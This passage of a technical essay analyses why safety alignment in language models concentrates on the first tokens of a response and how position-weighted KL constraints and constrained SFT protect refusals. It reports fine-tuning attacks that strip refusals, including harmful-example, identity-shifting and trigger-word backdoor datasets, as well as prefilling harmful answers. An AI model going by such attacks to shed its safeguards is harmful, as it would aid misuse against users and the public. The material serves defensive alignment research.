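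If β changes along the response, this shortcut fails. The value V_{t+1} is β_{t+1} times a logarithm, but the recursion divides it by β_t. That raises the inner expectation to the power β_{t+1}/β_t, which generally can't be moved outside the outer expectation. The intermediate values no longer cancel, so a response's probability depends on the values of its prefixes as well as on its final reward.

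Suppose a response has two tokens. The first token is either method A or method B, and the reference model picks each half the time. The second token is the answer, which the reference model gets right 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.

| Response | Reference | β = 0.5 at both tokens | β₁ = 2, β₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 45.0% | 79.3% | 57.9% |
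| B, correct | 5.0% | 8.8% | 18.6% |
| A, wrong | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| B, wrong | 45.0% | 10.7% | 22.6% |

The two correct responses keep their nine-to-one ratio under the uniform penalty. Under the weighted penalty, the ratio is about three to one, although both responses earn the same reward. The stricter first coefficient keeps the policy from dropping method B.

After B, however, the policy answers correctly 45% of the time under both penalties. The best continuation of a prefix depends only on the coefficients at later positions, so raising β₁ changes how often each opening occurs but not what the best policy does after it. A real network shares its parameters across positions, so raising β₁ may also change its continuations.

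One whole-response relation does survive. The solution for each token implies that β_t · ln(π*/π_ref) = V_{t+1} − V_t, and summing over the response gives

Σ_t β_t · ln( π*(y_t | x, y_{<t}) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_{<t}) ) = r(x, y) − V₁(x)

The weighted log-ratios add up to the reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO relies on this term cancelling between two responses to the same prompt. Shao and colleagues derive this result for the case in which both the coefficients and the rewards shrink by a factor of γ per token. In *Se-DPO* by Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), the solution at each position uses only that token's reward and omits the value of what follows, which leaves normalising terms that do not cancel.

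The recursion also requires each β_t to be fixed before the model chooses token t. The weights in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) don't meet this requirement because they depend on the finished responses. They come from a model's attention (the internal numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction) as it compares two responses. Huang and colleagues use a whole-response formula as an approximation and bound its total variation distance from the true optimum.

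The bound is too loose to be useful at the weights the paper actually uses. In one of the paper's datasets, preferred responses average 269 tokens, and the largest weight averages 12.4% of the total, about 33 times an equal share. Total variation can never exceed one, and at that length the bound falls below one only if every token's log-probability is within about 0.00003 nats of the reference model's. Training with the approximation may still produce good models, but this theorem does not explain why.

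### A refusal that depends on the first token

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the requests in Qi and colleagues' safety test. Suppose a reference model complies with a particular harmful request with the same probability, 0.015, and the first token of its response determines whether it complies or refuses.

The way to make compliance certain with the least divergence is to keep the reference's compliant responses in their existing proportions and drop all others. Each remaining response becomes 1/0.015 times as probable, so the sequence KL is ln(1/0.015), or about 4.2 nats. All of this divergence occurs at the first token, and the model can continue exactly as the reference would after the same opening. Averaged over a 300-token response, the divergence is only 0.014 nats per token. Ziegler and colleagues allowed a total of 10 nats for 24 tokens, more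 than twice the 4.2 nats needed here.

Now suppose that the KL at the first token may not exceed 0.05 nats. If q is the new probability of compliance, then

q · ln(q/0.015) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/0.985) ≤ 0.05

and q can be at most about 6.7%. The left side is the KL between the two models when the only recorded outcome is whether the opening leads to compliance. By the data-processing inequality, grouping outcomes in this way can never increase a KL divergence. The cap on the full next-token distribution therefore also caps the divergence over this single yes-or-no outcome, however the policy rearranges its vocabulary.

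| Cap on KL at the first token, nats | Highest possible chance of compliance |
|---|---|
| 0.014 | 3.9% |
| 0.05 | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 4.2 | 100% |

The first and last rows show the difference between a cap on every token and a limit on the average. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that when per-token divergences stay below a threshold, the sequence KL is at most that threshold times the expected number of tokens to which it applies. A cap of 0.014 nats on each of 300 tokens thus keeps the total to at most 4.2 nats, but a limit of 4.2 nats on the total still lets a single token exceed 0.014 nats. The prefix limits of Li and colleagues, translated to the KL direction in this example with δ = 0.014, would allow 4.2 nats over the whole response but only 0.014 on its first token.

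A large weight is weaker than a cap, because enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose a flawed reward model gives compliance 1 point more than refusal. With β = 0.1 everywhere, the best policy complies 99.7% of the time. Raising the first coefficient to 1 reduces this to 4.0%. But if the reward gap is 5 points, the best policy complies 69% of the time even with the higher coefficient.

The cap must also hold for each prompt separately. A cap of 0.05 nats on the average across prompts would allow the full 4.2 nats on about 1.2% of them, and harmful requests may well be rarer than that in ordinary training data. If the data contains no harmful requests, the penalty never directly measures the model's divergence on them.

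A cap on divergence at the first token also doesn't guarantee anything about harm that depends on later tokens. Suppose that, among the reference model's responses that open with a refusal, one in a thousand turns to harmful instructions at token 20. Fine-tuning could make that turn certain after every refusal without changing the first token. This would add 6.9 nats of divergence, all at token 20. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme version of this weakness in safety training, in which a model never writes the first token of a harmful answer but would be certain to complete the answer if that token were already there.

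### The case for and against uniform weights

With uniform weights, the data-processing inequality applies to every property of a complete response. If the sequence KL is at most 0.05 nats, any kind of response that has a probability of 1.5% under the reference model has a probability below 6.7% under the fine-tuned model. This bound holds whether the first token or the two-hundredth is decisive, so a developer does not need to know where in the response damage will occur.

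That guarantee leaves the model little room to learn, though. A limit of 0.05 nats over 300 tokens averages less than 0.0002 nats per token. Making a model always correct on a question that the reference answers correctly 10% of the time takes 2.3 nats. A uniform limit loose enough to allow that change would also allow compliance with the harmful request to rise well above 40%.

Position weights let a developer limit divergence more tightly at some tokens than at others. If the weighted sum is at most B, then K_m is at most B divided by the smallest weight among the first m tokens. Take B = 4.2, with weights of 10 on the first five tokens and 1 on the rest. The divergence over the first five tokens is then at most 0.42 nats, which limits compliance to about 22% if those tokens determine whether the model complies. A policy that matches the reference model on those tokens can still diverge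 by the full 4.2 nats later. But the limit on harm that depends on later tokens is no tighter than with uniform weights, and reducing the later weights to allow more learning would loosen it.

A uniform total gives some protection against local changes at unknown positions, but only on average. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers every stretch of k consecutive tokens in a text of n tokens. Each position belongs to at most k stretches, so the average KL per stretch is at most k/n times the total. For stretches of 20 tokens in a response of 300, if the total is 4.2 nats, the average is at most 0.28 nats, but the opening stretch could still contain all 4.2.

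The sequence KL also doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text, provided both models use the same division. Splitting one word into two tokens splits its contribution to the KL but leaves the sum unchanged. Under position weights, the same split can change the word's weight, and it shifts every later token by one position. A schedule tuned to the refusals of one model may therefore need adjusting for a model with a different tokenizer.

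Position weights have an advantage over uniform weights when the reward misses some harm and the developer has independent evidence of which tokens control it. If the reward measured every harm, extra weight on the opening tokens would mainly restrict useful changes there. There is a separate reason to make trust regions stricter for early tokens, which is that one bound on the error of an update grows with the number of tokens still to come.

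## Where in a response fine-tuning changes a model

Much of the evidence that opening tokens control refusals comes from Qi and colleagues. They compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their pretrained base models. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 wrote harmful answers to the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. The researchers then ran each chat model and its base on these answers and computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at every position. For both pairs, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

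The curve describes how a chat model would continue a harmful answer that had already begun. The low values at later positions mean that it would continue much as its base model does. The curve is not the chain-rule breakdown D₁, D₂ and so on, because the prefixes come from harmful answers that the chat models would almost never write.

### How refusals begin

The chat models' refusals nearly always begin the same way. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues gave the base models, which had no safety training, similar openings to continue. GPT-4 scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

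| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Even the least effective of the five refusal openings tested cut the Llama base model's rate of harmful responses to 16.4%. Text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making the model open with a refusal, without changing how it continues.

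Qi and colleagues also suggest why safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens. People who write example responses do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what it would write after one. The later tokens then offer little protection. When Llama-2-7B-Chat had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its responses were harmful, rising to 57.0% with the first 40 tokens.

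### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Later fine-tuning can undo this behaviour within a few gradient steps. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

At the start of this training, the loss was much higher at the first few tokens than later, because the chat model gave compliant openings a very low probability. The gradients at those tokens were large too. After a few steps, the KL divergence from the original chat model was also greatest there. This time the prefixes came from the fine-tuned model's own responses, so by the chain rule, the per-token divergences add up to the divergence over whole responses, averaged over the benchmark's requests.

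The researchers saw the same large gradients at early tokens when fine-tuning on two harmless datasets, one for turning questions into database queries and the other for summarising chat conversations. A chat model usually begins its answers to ordinary requests with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in these datasets start directly with the query or the summary. This mismatch makes the loss high at the start of the response, even though nothing in the data concerns safety.

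After ten steps, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% with the database queries and to 22.1% with the summaries. After more than 600 steps, the rates were 14.9% and 25.5%, so nearly nine tenths of the increase happened in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the large updates to the openings of ordinary responses also disturb the openings of refusals. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that the early positions are responsible, because the model was also training on later tokens during those ten steps. Their experiment with a stricter limit on the first tokens tests this more directly.

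### Expected harm, token by token

These measurements leave open why safety training concentrates on the opening. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the concentration from the training objective. The model minimises

λ · E[ harm(y) ] + KL( π ‖ π_base )

where harm(y) is a score between 0 and 1 for the whole response. This is the uniform penalty again, with harm as a negative reward and λ in the role of 1/β.

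Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished response given its first t tokens. The average of h_t over the model's possible choices of token t equals h_{t−1}, because h_{t−1} already accounts for everything that might come next. This property makes h_t a martingale. The final harm is the initial expectation plus the changes h_t − h_{t−1} at each token. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the variance of harm. Young calls the mean square of the change at position t the harm information, I_t.

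As before, let g_t be the gradient of the log-probability of token t. The gradient of expected harm is the expected product of the final harm and g₁ + … + g_T. Writing the harm as a sum of surprises splits this into products of one surprise and one g_t. When the surprise comes from an earlier token, the product averages to zero because g_t does. When it comes from a later token, the product averages to zero because the surprise does. That leaves only the products in which both belong to the same token:

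gradient at position t = E[ Cov( h_t, g_t ) ]

The covariance is over the possible choices of token t after a given prefix, and the expectation is over prefixes. If every choice leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. So if the first k tokens always determine whether the response is harmful, no later token contributes to the gradient. Otherwise, the squared size of the gradient at position t is at most I_t times a bound on how strongly the parameters affect the model's token probabilities.

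Suppose a base model opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal half the time. The response turns out harmful 10% of the time after a refusal and 90% of the time after a compliant opening, and the second token determines whether it is harmful.

| Token | Expected harm afterwards | I_t | Rise in expected harm if the log-odds of the more harmful choice rise by a small ε | D_t in nats at λ = 0.5 |
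|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.20 ε | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 ε | 0.011 |
| 3 and later | unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how far the best policy moves from the base model at each token. At the optimum, the gradient of the KL penalty balances the gradient that reduces harm. Close to the base model, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the parameters, so its gradient is proportional to that change. The optimal change is therefore proportional to λ times the harm gradient, and the divergence D_t is of order λ²I_t. For a policy that can take any form, D_t is close to ½λ²I_t, or 0.020 and 0.011 nats in this example.

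### What the theorem assumes

The equilibrium result assumes that each position has its own parameters and that λ is small, but safety training makes a large change. If the policy can take any form and harm is either 0 or 1, the optimum lowers the log-odds of harm by exactly λ. For a request with average rates, going from the Llama base model's 68.6% to the chat model's 1.5% takes a λ of about 5. At that λ, the formula ½λ²I_t, summed over positions, gives a divergence of 2.7 nats, but the exact figure is 1.1.

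The conclusion about later tokens is more robust than the formula because it also follows from Brown and colleagues' exact per-token solution, which holds for any β.

In an appendix, Young analyzes real language models, which share parameters across positions. In these models, the divergence at later positions can be above zero even when I_t is zero, but the change there is uncorrelated with harm. The appendix proposes testing this by comparing a chat model with its base model after a harmful prefix. Their predictions should differ, but the chat model should be no more likely than the base model to start refusing.

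The theorem is also difficult to apply to harmful prefixes. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses kept rising between five and 40 supplied tokens, so five tokens do not seem to settle the outcome, though the average doesn't show how much remains open for any single request. The gradient at these positions may be small mainly because the model rarely writes such prefixes itself. I_t is an average over prefixes, weighted by how often the model writes them. If a model opens compliantly once in a thousand responses, and token 20 then decides with even odds whether it returns to refusing, those responses add only 0.00025 to I₂₀. Qi and colleagues give a similar explanation of RLHF. A position with a low I_t can therefore still be important when someone else has written the prefix.

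### Other explanations

Two other papers attribute the concentration to next-token training itself. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that gradients weaken along the response. They propose that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients. They also propose that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. On HEx-PHI, they found that the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 nats at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones.

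That profile fits their account, but it fits the others equally well. The argument about parameters is also doubtful, because a transformer has no separate weights for early positions.

Bach and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to the test that Young proposes. They forced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to start with four tokens of a harmful answer. At each later step, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the gap. This cut successful attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%. Amplifying the remaining difference between the two models brought back refusals, which suggests that this difference is related to safety. But the experiment doesn't refute the theorem, because the fifth token may still fall within the part of the response that determines the outcome.

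Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the observation that language models tend to continue whatever they have begun. Once a response has opened with a refusal, the base model already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so training has little left to change there. They prove for SFT and DPO that if the base model gives each token after some position a probability above 1 − ε, the gradients at those later positions are initially at most proportional to √ε, and they stay small if the training steps are small enough.

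Lyu and colleagues checked the premise by measuring the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the tokens of refusals and harmful answers for 256 requests. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at what Lyu and colleagues describe as around 0.5. They point out that this is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are equally acceptable, and treat it as evidence for a weaker version of the premise.

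The softer version explains much less, though. When ε is 0.5, the theorem's bound is no tighter than one that holds for any model. The training signal on a token's own logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This signal can never exceed 1, and it averages 0.5 when the average probability is 0.5, so by this measure the model's confidence reduces the signal at later tokens by at most about half.

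All three accounts predict that ordinary safety training will mostly change the opening of a response, but for different reasons. In Young's account, later tokens change little because they no longer affect the harm score. Lyu and colleagues instead attribute this to the model already predicting those tokens, whether or not they affect harm. This account applies more naturally to the harmless datasets, which have no harm score but do have unexpected openings. Bach and colleagues expect early positions to dominate in next-token training generally.

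Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is only part of the problem. They found that a short harmful passage can redirect a response even after a long refusal. The opening can therefore determine the rest of a response when the model writes all of it, but may not when someone else inserts text.

### Models that decide later

A model that settles the outcome later in its response helps separate these explanations. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. In one version, a program compared the decision with the known nature of the conversation. The model had to write a reply, but the reply's content did not affect the reward.

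The KL divergence between the trained model and an untrained copy with the same instructions was spread over the assessment, peaked around where the decision usually comes, and then faded. The covariance argument predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if gradients simply weaken with position.

This measurement is indirect, however, because Ma and colleagues computed the divergence along responses from the original model without the special instructions, and those responses contain no decision line. The peak falls where the trained model usually writes its decision, but the tokens measured there are not decision tokens. Models given the instructions, trained or not, also diverged sharply from the original model at the first token, because the required format begins differently. High divergence at the start of a response can therefore reflect a change in formatting.

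Their interventions give stronger evidence. On 104 attack conversations held out from training, they overwrote the model's decision and let it write only the reply. Forcing the untrained copies to refuse made every reply safe, while forcing them to comply made safety fall sharply. The decision therefore controls the reply, at least before training.

After training, replies remained far safer than the untrained model's even when the researchers forced the decision to comply. For Llama with the program-checked reward, they were about as safe as usual. This is surprising because that reward did not depend on what the reply said, so its expected gradient on the wording was zero. Most likely, the change carried over from the earlier tokens through shared parameters. Young allows for such changes and shows that they are uncorrelated with harm as the training objective scores it, but here they seem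 to have affected harm that the objective did not score.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *SAVeR²* that divergence from the base model stayed high across token positions on safety prompts and low on general prompts, with no marked early peak. They trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Another language model scored whether the reasoning analysed the safety of the request, whether the reasoning and the answer were free of harmful content, whether the two agreed, and whether the answer was useful.

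Because these rewards depend on the reasoning as well as the answer, many tokens can change the score, so by the covariance argument the divergence should be spread over many positions. But Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 100 examples with a fixed pattern of safety reasoning before the reinforcement learning. A sustained divergence could come partly from that new style, and KL alone cannot separate its effect from that of the rewards. Whatever the cause, the contrast between prompts matters for position weights, because a schedule that depends only on position gives token 200 of a safety analysis the same weight as token 200 of a mathematical proof.

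### Position and token identity

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tried to separate the effect of a token's position from that of its identity. They took 500 responses of Qwen3-0.6B to harmful requests and compared the model's predictions with those of the same model with an added safety prompt. The divergence spiked within the first ten tokens and declined after about the thirtieth.

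They then listed the ten tokens with the largest divergence and split each token's divergence into the average for its position and an excess specific to the token. The list included words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and formatting marks such as the double asterisk for bold text. For these tokens, the excess was larger than the positional average, so the safety prompt changed the predictions much more at some tokens than at others at the same position.

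The result probably overstates how much a token's identity matters, because Fu and colleagues chose the tokens for their large divergence, and such tokens will tend to diverge more than is typical at their positions. The comparison also covers only one small model and a change that came from a prompt, and fine-tuning may distribute its changes differently. Still, it suggests that weighting the first ten positions would add weight to many tokens that have little to do with the choice to comply.

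Early position is best understood as a proxy for the tokens that determine the outcome. It is a good proxy when a chat model answers immediately and begins nearly all its refusals with the same few words. But if a model writes an assessment or a long chain of thought before its answer, limiting divergence on the first five tokens may mostly preserve the format of the response.

A developer could look for the decisive tokens directly by sampling many continuations from successive prefixes of a response and recording where the share of harmful ones jumps. With 100 continuations per prefix, the standard error of each share is at most five percentage points, but covering every position in a 300-token response would take 30,000 continuations. Using token position requires no sampling, which makes it attractive even where position is a rough guide to which tokens are decisive.

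## Restricting change at the first tokens during supervised fine-tuning

Constrained SFT chooses which tokens to protect by position alone. Qi and colleagues designed it to test the prediction that, if the first few tokens control refusals, keeping their probabilities close to the original model's should preserve refusals even when the training data is harmful. They had in mind companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Such a company cannot guarantee that the data is harmless, but it runs the training and can choose the loss.

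### The loss and its gradient

Let π_aligned be the chat model before fine-tuning, which serves as the reference model. For each token y_t of a training response, ordinary SFT minimises −ln π(y_t | x, y_{<t}). Constrained SFT replaces that term with

ℓ_t = −(2/β_t) · ln σ( β_t · ln( π(y_t | x, y_{<t}) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_{<t}) ) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. Let Δ_t be the aligned model's log-probability for the training token minus the trained model's. It starts at zero and becomes negative as the token becomes more probable. The loss is then (2/β_t) · ln(1 + exp(β_t Δ_t)), and differentiating it gives

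gradient of ℓ_t = −2σ(β_t Δ_t) · g_t

where g_t is again the gradient of the token's log-probability. The gradient in ordinary SFT is −g_t, so the new loss multiplies each token's usual gradient by the weight 2σ(β_t Δ_t).

| Change in the token's log-probability since the start | Weight at β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 1 nat | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise of 1 nat | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
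| Rise of 3 nats | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.005 |

For very small β_t, the loss equals −ln π(y_t | x, y_{<t}) plus a constant, which is ordinary SFT. For very large β_t, it approaches 2 · max(Δ_t, 0). This limit is zero when the training token is at least as probable as under the aligned model, and twice the shortfall in log-probability otherwise.

Qi and colleagues prove that the large-β loss reaches its minimum only when the trained model matches the aligned one exactly. The proof assumes that every token in the vocabulary can follow every prefix in the data, which is not true of real datasets. For example, if each harmful request comes with one compliant answer, no example opens with "I cannot", and the large-β loss is zero even for a model that is certain to comply.

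The loss stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen enough, but does not pull it back down. A KL penalty pulls the model back toward the reference model, with a gradient that grows as the two diverge. Kaczér and colleagues used a KL penalty in their SFT runs on harmful data.

The loss slows learning more for tokens that were less probable at the start. As a rough model, suppose a token's log-probability rises at a rate proportional to its weight. A rise of u nats, which takes u units of training under ordinary SFT, then takes u/2 + (e^{βu} − 1)/(2β) units under this loss. The next table gives the ratio of the two training times for a token that has to reach a probability of 50%.

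| Probability under the aligned model | Slowdown at β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.02 times | 1.1 times | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 1.1 times | 2.1 times | 160 times |
| One in a million | 1.5 times | 54 times | about 5 billion times |

The calculation ignores the optimiser and the parameters that tokens share, so only its qualitative pattern is informative. Even with the same β everywhere, the loss barely restricts tokens to which the aligned model already gave a reasonable probability, and it almost blocks those that were extremely rare. A chat model gives a very low probability to compliant answers to harmful requests, so a uniform β already restricts them more than most ordinary text.

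The loss is also computed only on the training examples. If these contain no harmful requests, the loss can protect refusals only indirectly, through shared parameters. Limiting changes to the openings of ordinary responses may also reduce changes to refusals.

### The link to reinforcement learning

The loss contains no KL divergence, but Qi and colleagues derive it from an objective that subtracts β_t times the per-token KL at each position. The best policy under this objective has the exponential form given earlier. Taking logarithms expresses V(s, a), the value of continuing a prefix s with token a, through that policy and a normalising term Z(s):

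V(s, a) = β_t · ln( π*(a | s)/π_aligned(a | s) ) + β_t · ln Z(s)

An SFT dataset has no rewards. The derivation therefore assumes that the training token is preferable to what the aligned model would typically write. It sets the probability of this preference to σ of a difference, namely the value of the training token minus the average value of tokens drawn from the aligned model. DPO models preferences in the same way, with a rejected response in place of the average. Substituting the formula for V cancels Z(s) and leaves

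σ( β_t · ln( π*(y_t | s)/π_aligned(y_t | s) ) + β_t · KL( π_aligned(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s) ) )

The KL term is never negative, so dropping it gives a lower bound on the probability. Constrained SFT maximises the logarithm of that bound, divided by β_t and summed over tokens. (The paper writes this KL with its arguments in the opposite order, but the bound holds for either order.)

Dividing by β_t keeps the initial gradient at each token from being proportional to β_t. Without it, a token with β = 2 would start with 20 times the gradient of one with β = 0.1, so the stricter setting would speed up early change at the tokens it should protect.

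The derivation supports reading β_t as the strength of a KL penalty at position t. It does not show that training will reach the best policy under that penalty, because the final loss depends only on the probabilities of tokens in the data. Qi and colleagues treat the dropped term as a constant. If training could change it, the objective would favour a larger divergence, so keeping the term would not have helped to keep the model close to the reference.

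### Results on harmful and harmless data

The experiments use the schedule given earlier, with β at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth and 0.1 afterwards. The paper does not explain why the first token is constrained less than the next four. One possible reason is that responses in many downstream datasets begin differently from a chat model's, so the first token needs more room to change.

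The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on three harmful datasets:

- The "harmful examples" set has 100 harmful requests with harmful answers.
- The "identity shifting" set has 100 examples that teach the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to open every answer with an affirmative phrase.
- The "backdoor" set pairs 100 harmful requests with refusals, and another 100 with harmful answers. Each request in the second group ends with three nonsense words that serve as a trigger.

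They also used three harmless datasets: Samsum (chat summaries), SQL Create Context (database queries) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives attack success rates on harmful requests after training, averaged over three runs. Before training, no rate exceeded 1.8%.

| Training data | Llama, standard SFT | Llama, constrained SFT | Gemma, standard SFT | Gemma, constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
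| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Backdoor, trigger absent | 7.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data hardly affected Gemma's refusals even under standard SFT, so the constraint had little damage to prevent. Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's, which may partly explain the small effect.

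The models still gained most of the benefit of fine-tuning on the harmless datasets. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25.5% to 41.7% with standard SFT and to 37.4% with the constraint, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the improvement. On Samsum, its score for word overlap with the reference summaries was 51.7 with standard SFT and 50.1 with the constraint. On database queries, the scores were 99.1 and 98.5. Gemma lost at most 0.6 points on any of the three tasks, and its GSM8K accuracy was 63.6% with the constraint and 63.3% without.

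Constrained SFT also needs little extra computation. The aligned model's probabilities for the training tokens never change, so a program can compute them once and store one number per token. On the three harmless datasets, training took 5% to 7% longer than standard SFT.

### What warmup contributes

The Llama figures above reflect both the constraint and learning-rate warmup, which the standard runs did not use. Warmup starts with a very small learning rate and raises it gradually, here over the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues added it because the constraint has no effect before the first update, when Δ_t is zero, every weight is 1, and the gradient is that of ordinary SFT for any β_t. A few steps at the full learning rate can then damage refusals before these weights have fallen, and the loss will not undo that damage.

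The paper's appendix reports all four combinations for Llama:

| Training data | Standard SFT | Standard SFT with warmup | Constrained SFT | Constrained SFT with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
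| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

On harmful examples, warmup alone does nothing, and the constraint provides most of the protection. Training on 100 examples with a batch size of 64 for 25 epochs takes 50 steps, which leaves the model plenty of time after the warmup to learn to comply. Protecting against identity shifting requires both warmup and the constraint. The constraint alone lowers the rate by only ten points.

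When this Llama model is fine-tuned on the harmless datasets, by contrast, warmup alone prevents nearly all the measured damage, though it covers only the first ten of more than 600 steps. On Samsum, it lowers the attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, compared with 3.2% when warmup and the constraint are combined. That difference is about two responses on a test of 330 requests. The constraint without warmup barely changes the Samsum result, although it does protect refusals on the database queries.

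This fits the earlier finding that most of the damage from harmless data occurs in the first ten steps. It also weakens the case for position weights in this setting, because warmup shrinks the updates regardless of token position. Large updates early in training seem to be the problem. They may do harm mainly by changing the opening tokens, but these runs do not test that separately.

Others have found similar effects. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that better training settings alone could keep the attack success rate below 5% after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B on harmless data, compared with 16% in earlier reports. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, repeated constrained SFT on the 100 harmful examples with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They measured an attack success rate of 25.2% without warmup and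 6.1% with it, close to the original 29.1% and 4.6%. (Their text describes warmup as increasing harm, but their figures show the opposite.)

However, warmup does not always keep the attack success rate low when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data. An and colleagues also fine-tuned the newer Gemma-3-4B-IT on Samsum, with warmup in every run. Its attack success rate still reached 24.8% with standard SFT and 15.8% with the constraint.

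### The same loss with a uniform β

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama with the same β at every position to check that the gain came from the stricter setting at early tokens. This comparison is the most informative one for choosing between uniform and weighted constraints, because both runs use the same form of loss.

| Result after training | Weighted β | Uniform β = 0.1 | Uniform β = 0.5 | Uniform β = 2 |
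|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, harmful examples | 4.6% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| Attack success, identity shifting | 8.1% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| Attack success, backdoor with trigger | 10.9% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| Attack success, Samsum | 3.2% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Attack success, SQL Create Context | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Attack success, GSM8K | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
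| Samsum score | 50.1 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 |
| SQL Create Context score | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 37.4% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% |

A uniform β of 0.1 gives almost the same results as standard SFT with warmup, as expected from the small-β limit. The weighted schedule differs from the uniform one only at the first five tokens, yet it lowers the attack success rate on harmful examples from 86.2% to 4.6%, while the GSM8K score drops by two points. This is strong evidence that, for this model and these attacks, a strict constraint on the first five tokens is enough to preserve most refusals.

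Whether the rest of the response has to be left nearly free is much less clear, because a uniform β of 0.5 also prevents most of the harm. With standard SFT with warmup as the baseline, it achieves 97% of the weighted schedule's reduction on harmful examples, about 75% on identity shifting and 81% on the backdoor. The remaining gap on harmful examples, 7.2% versus 4.6%, is about nine responses out of 330. On the three harmless datasets, neither setting is consistently safer.

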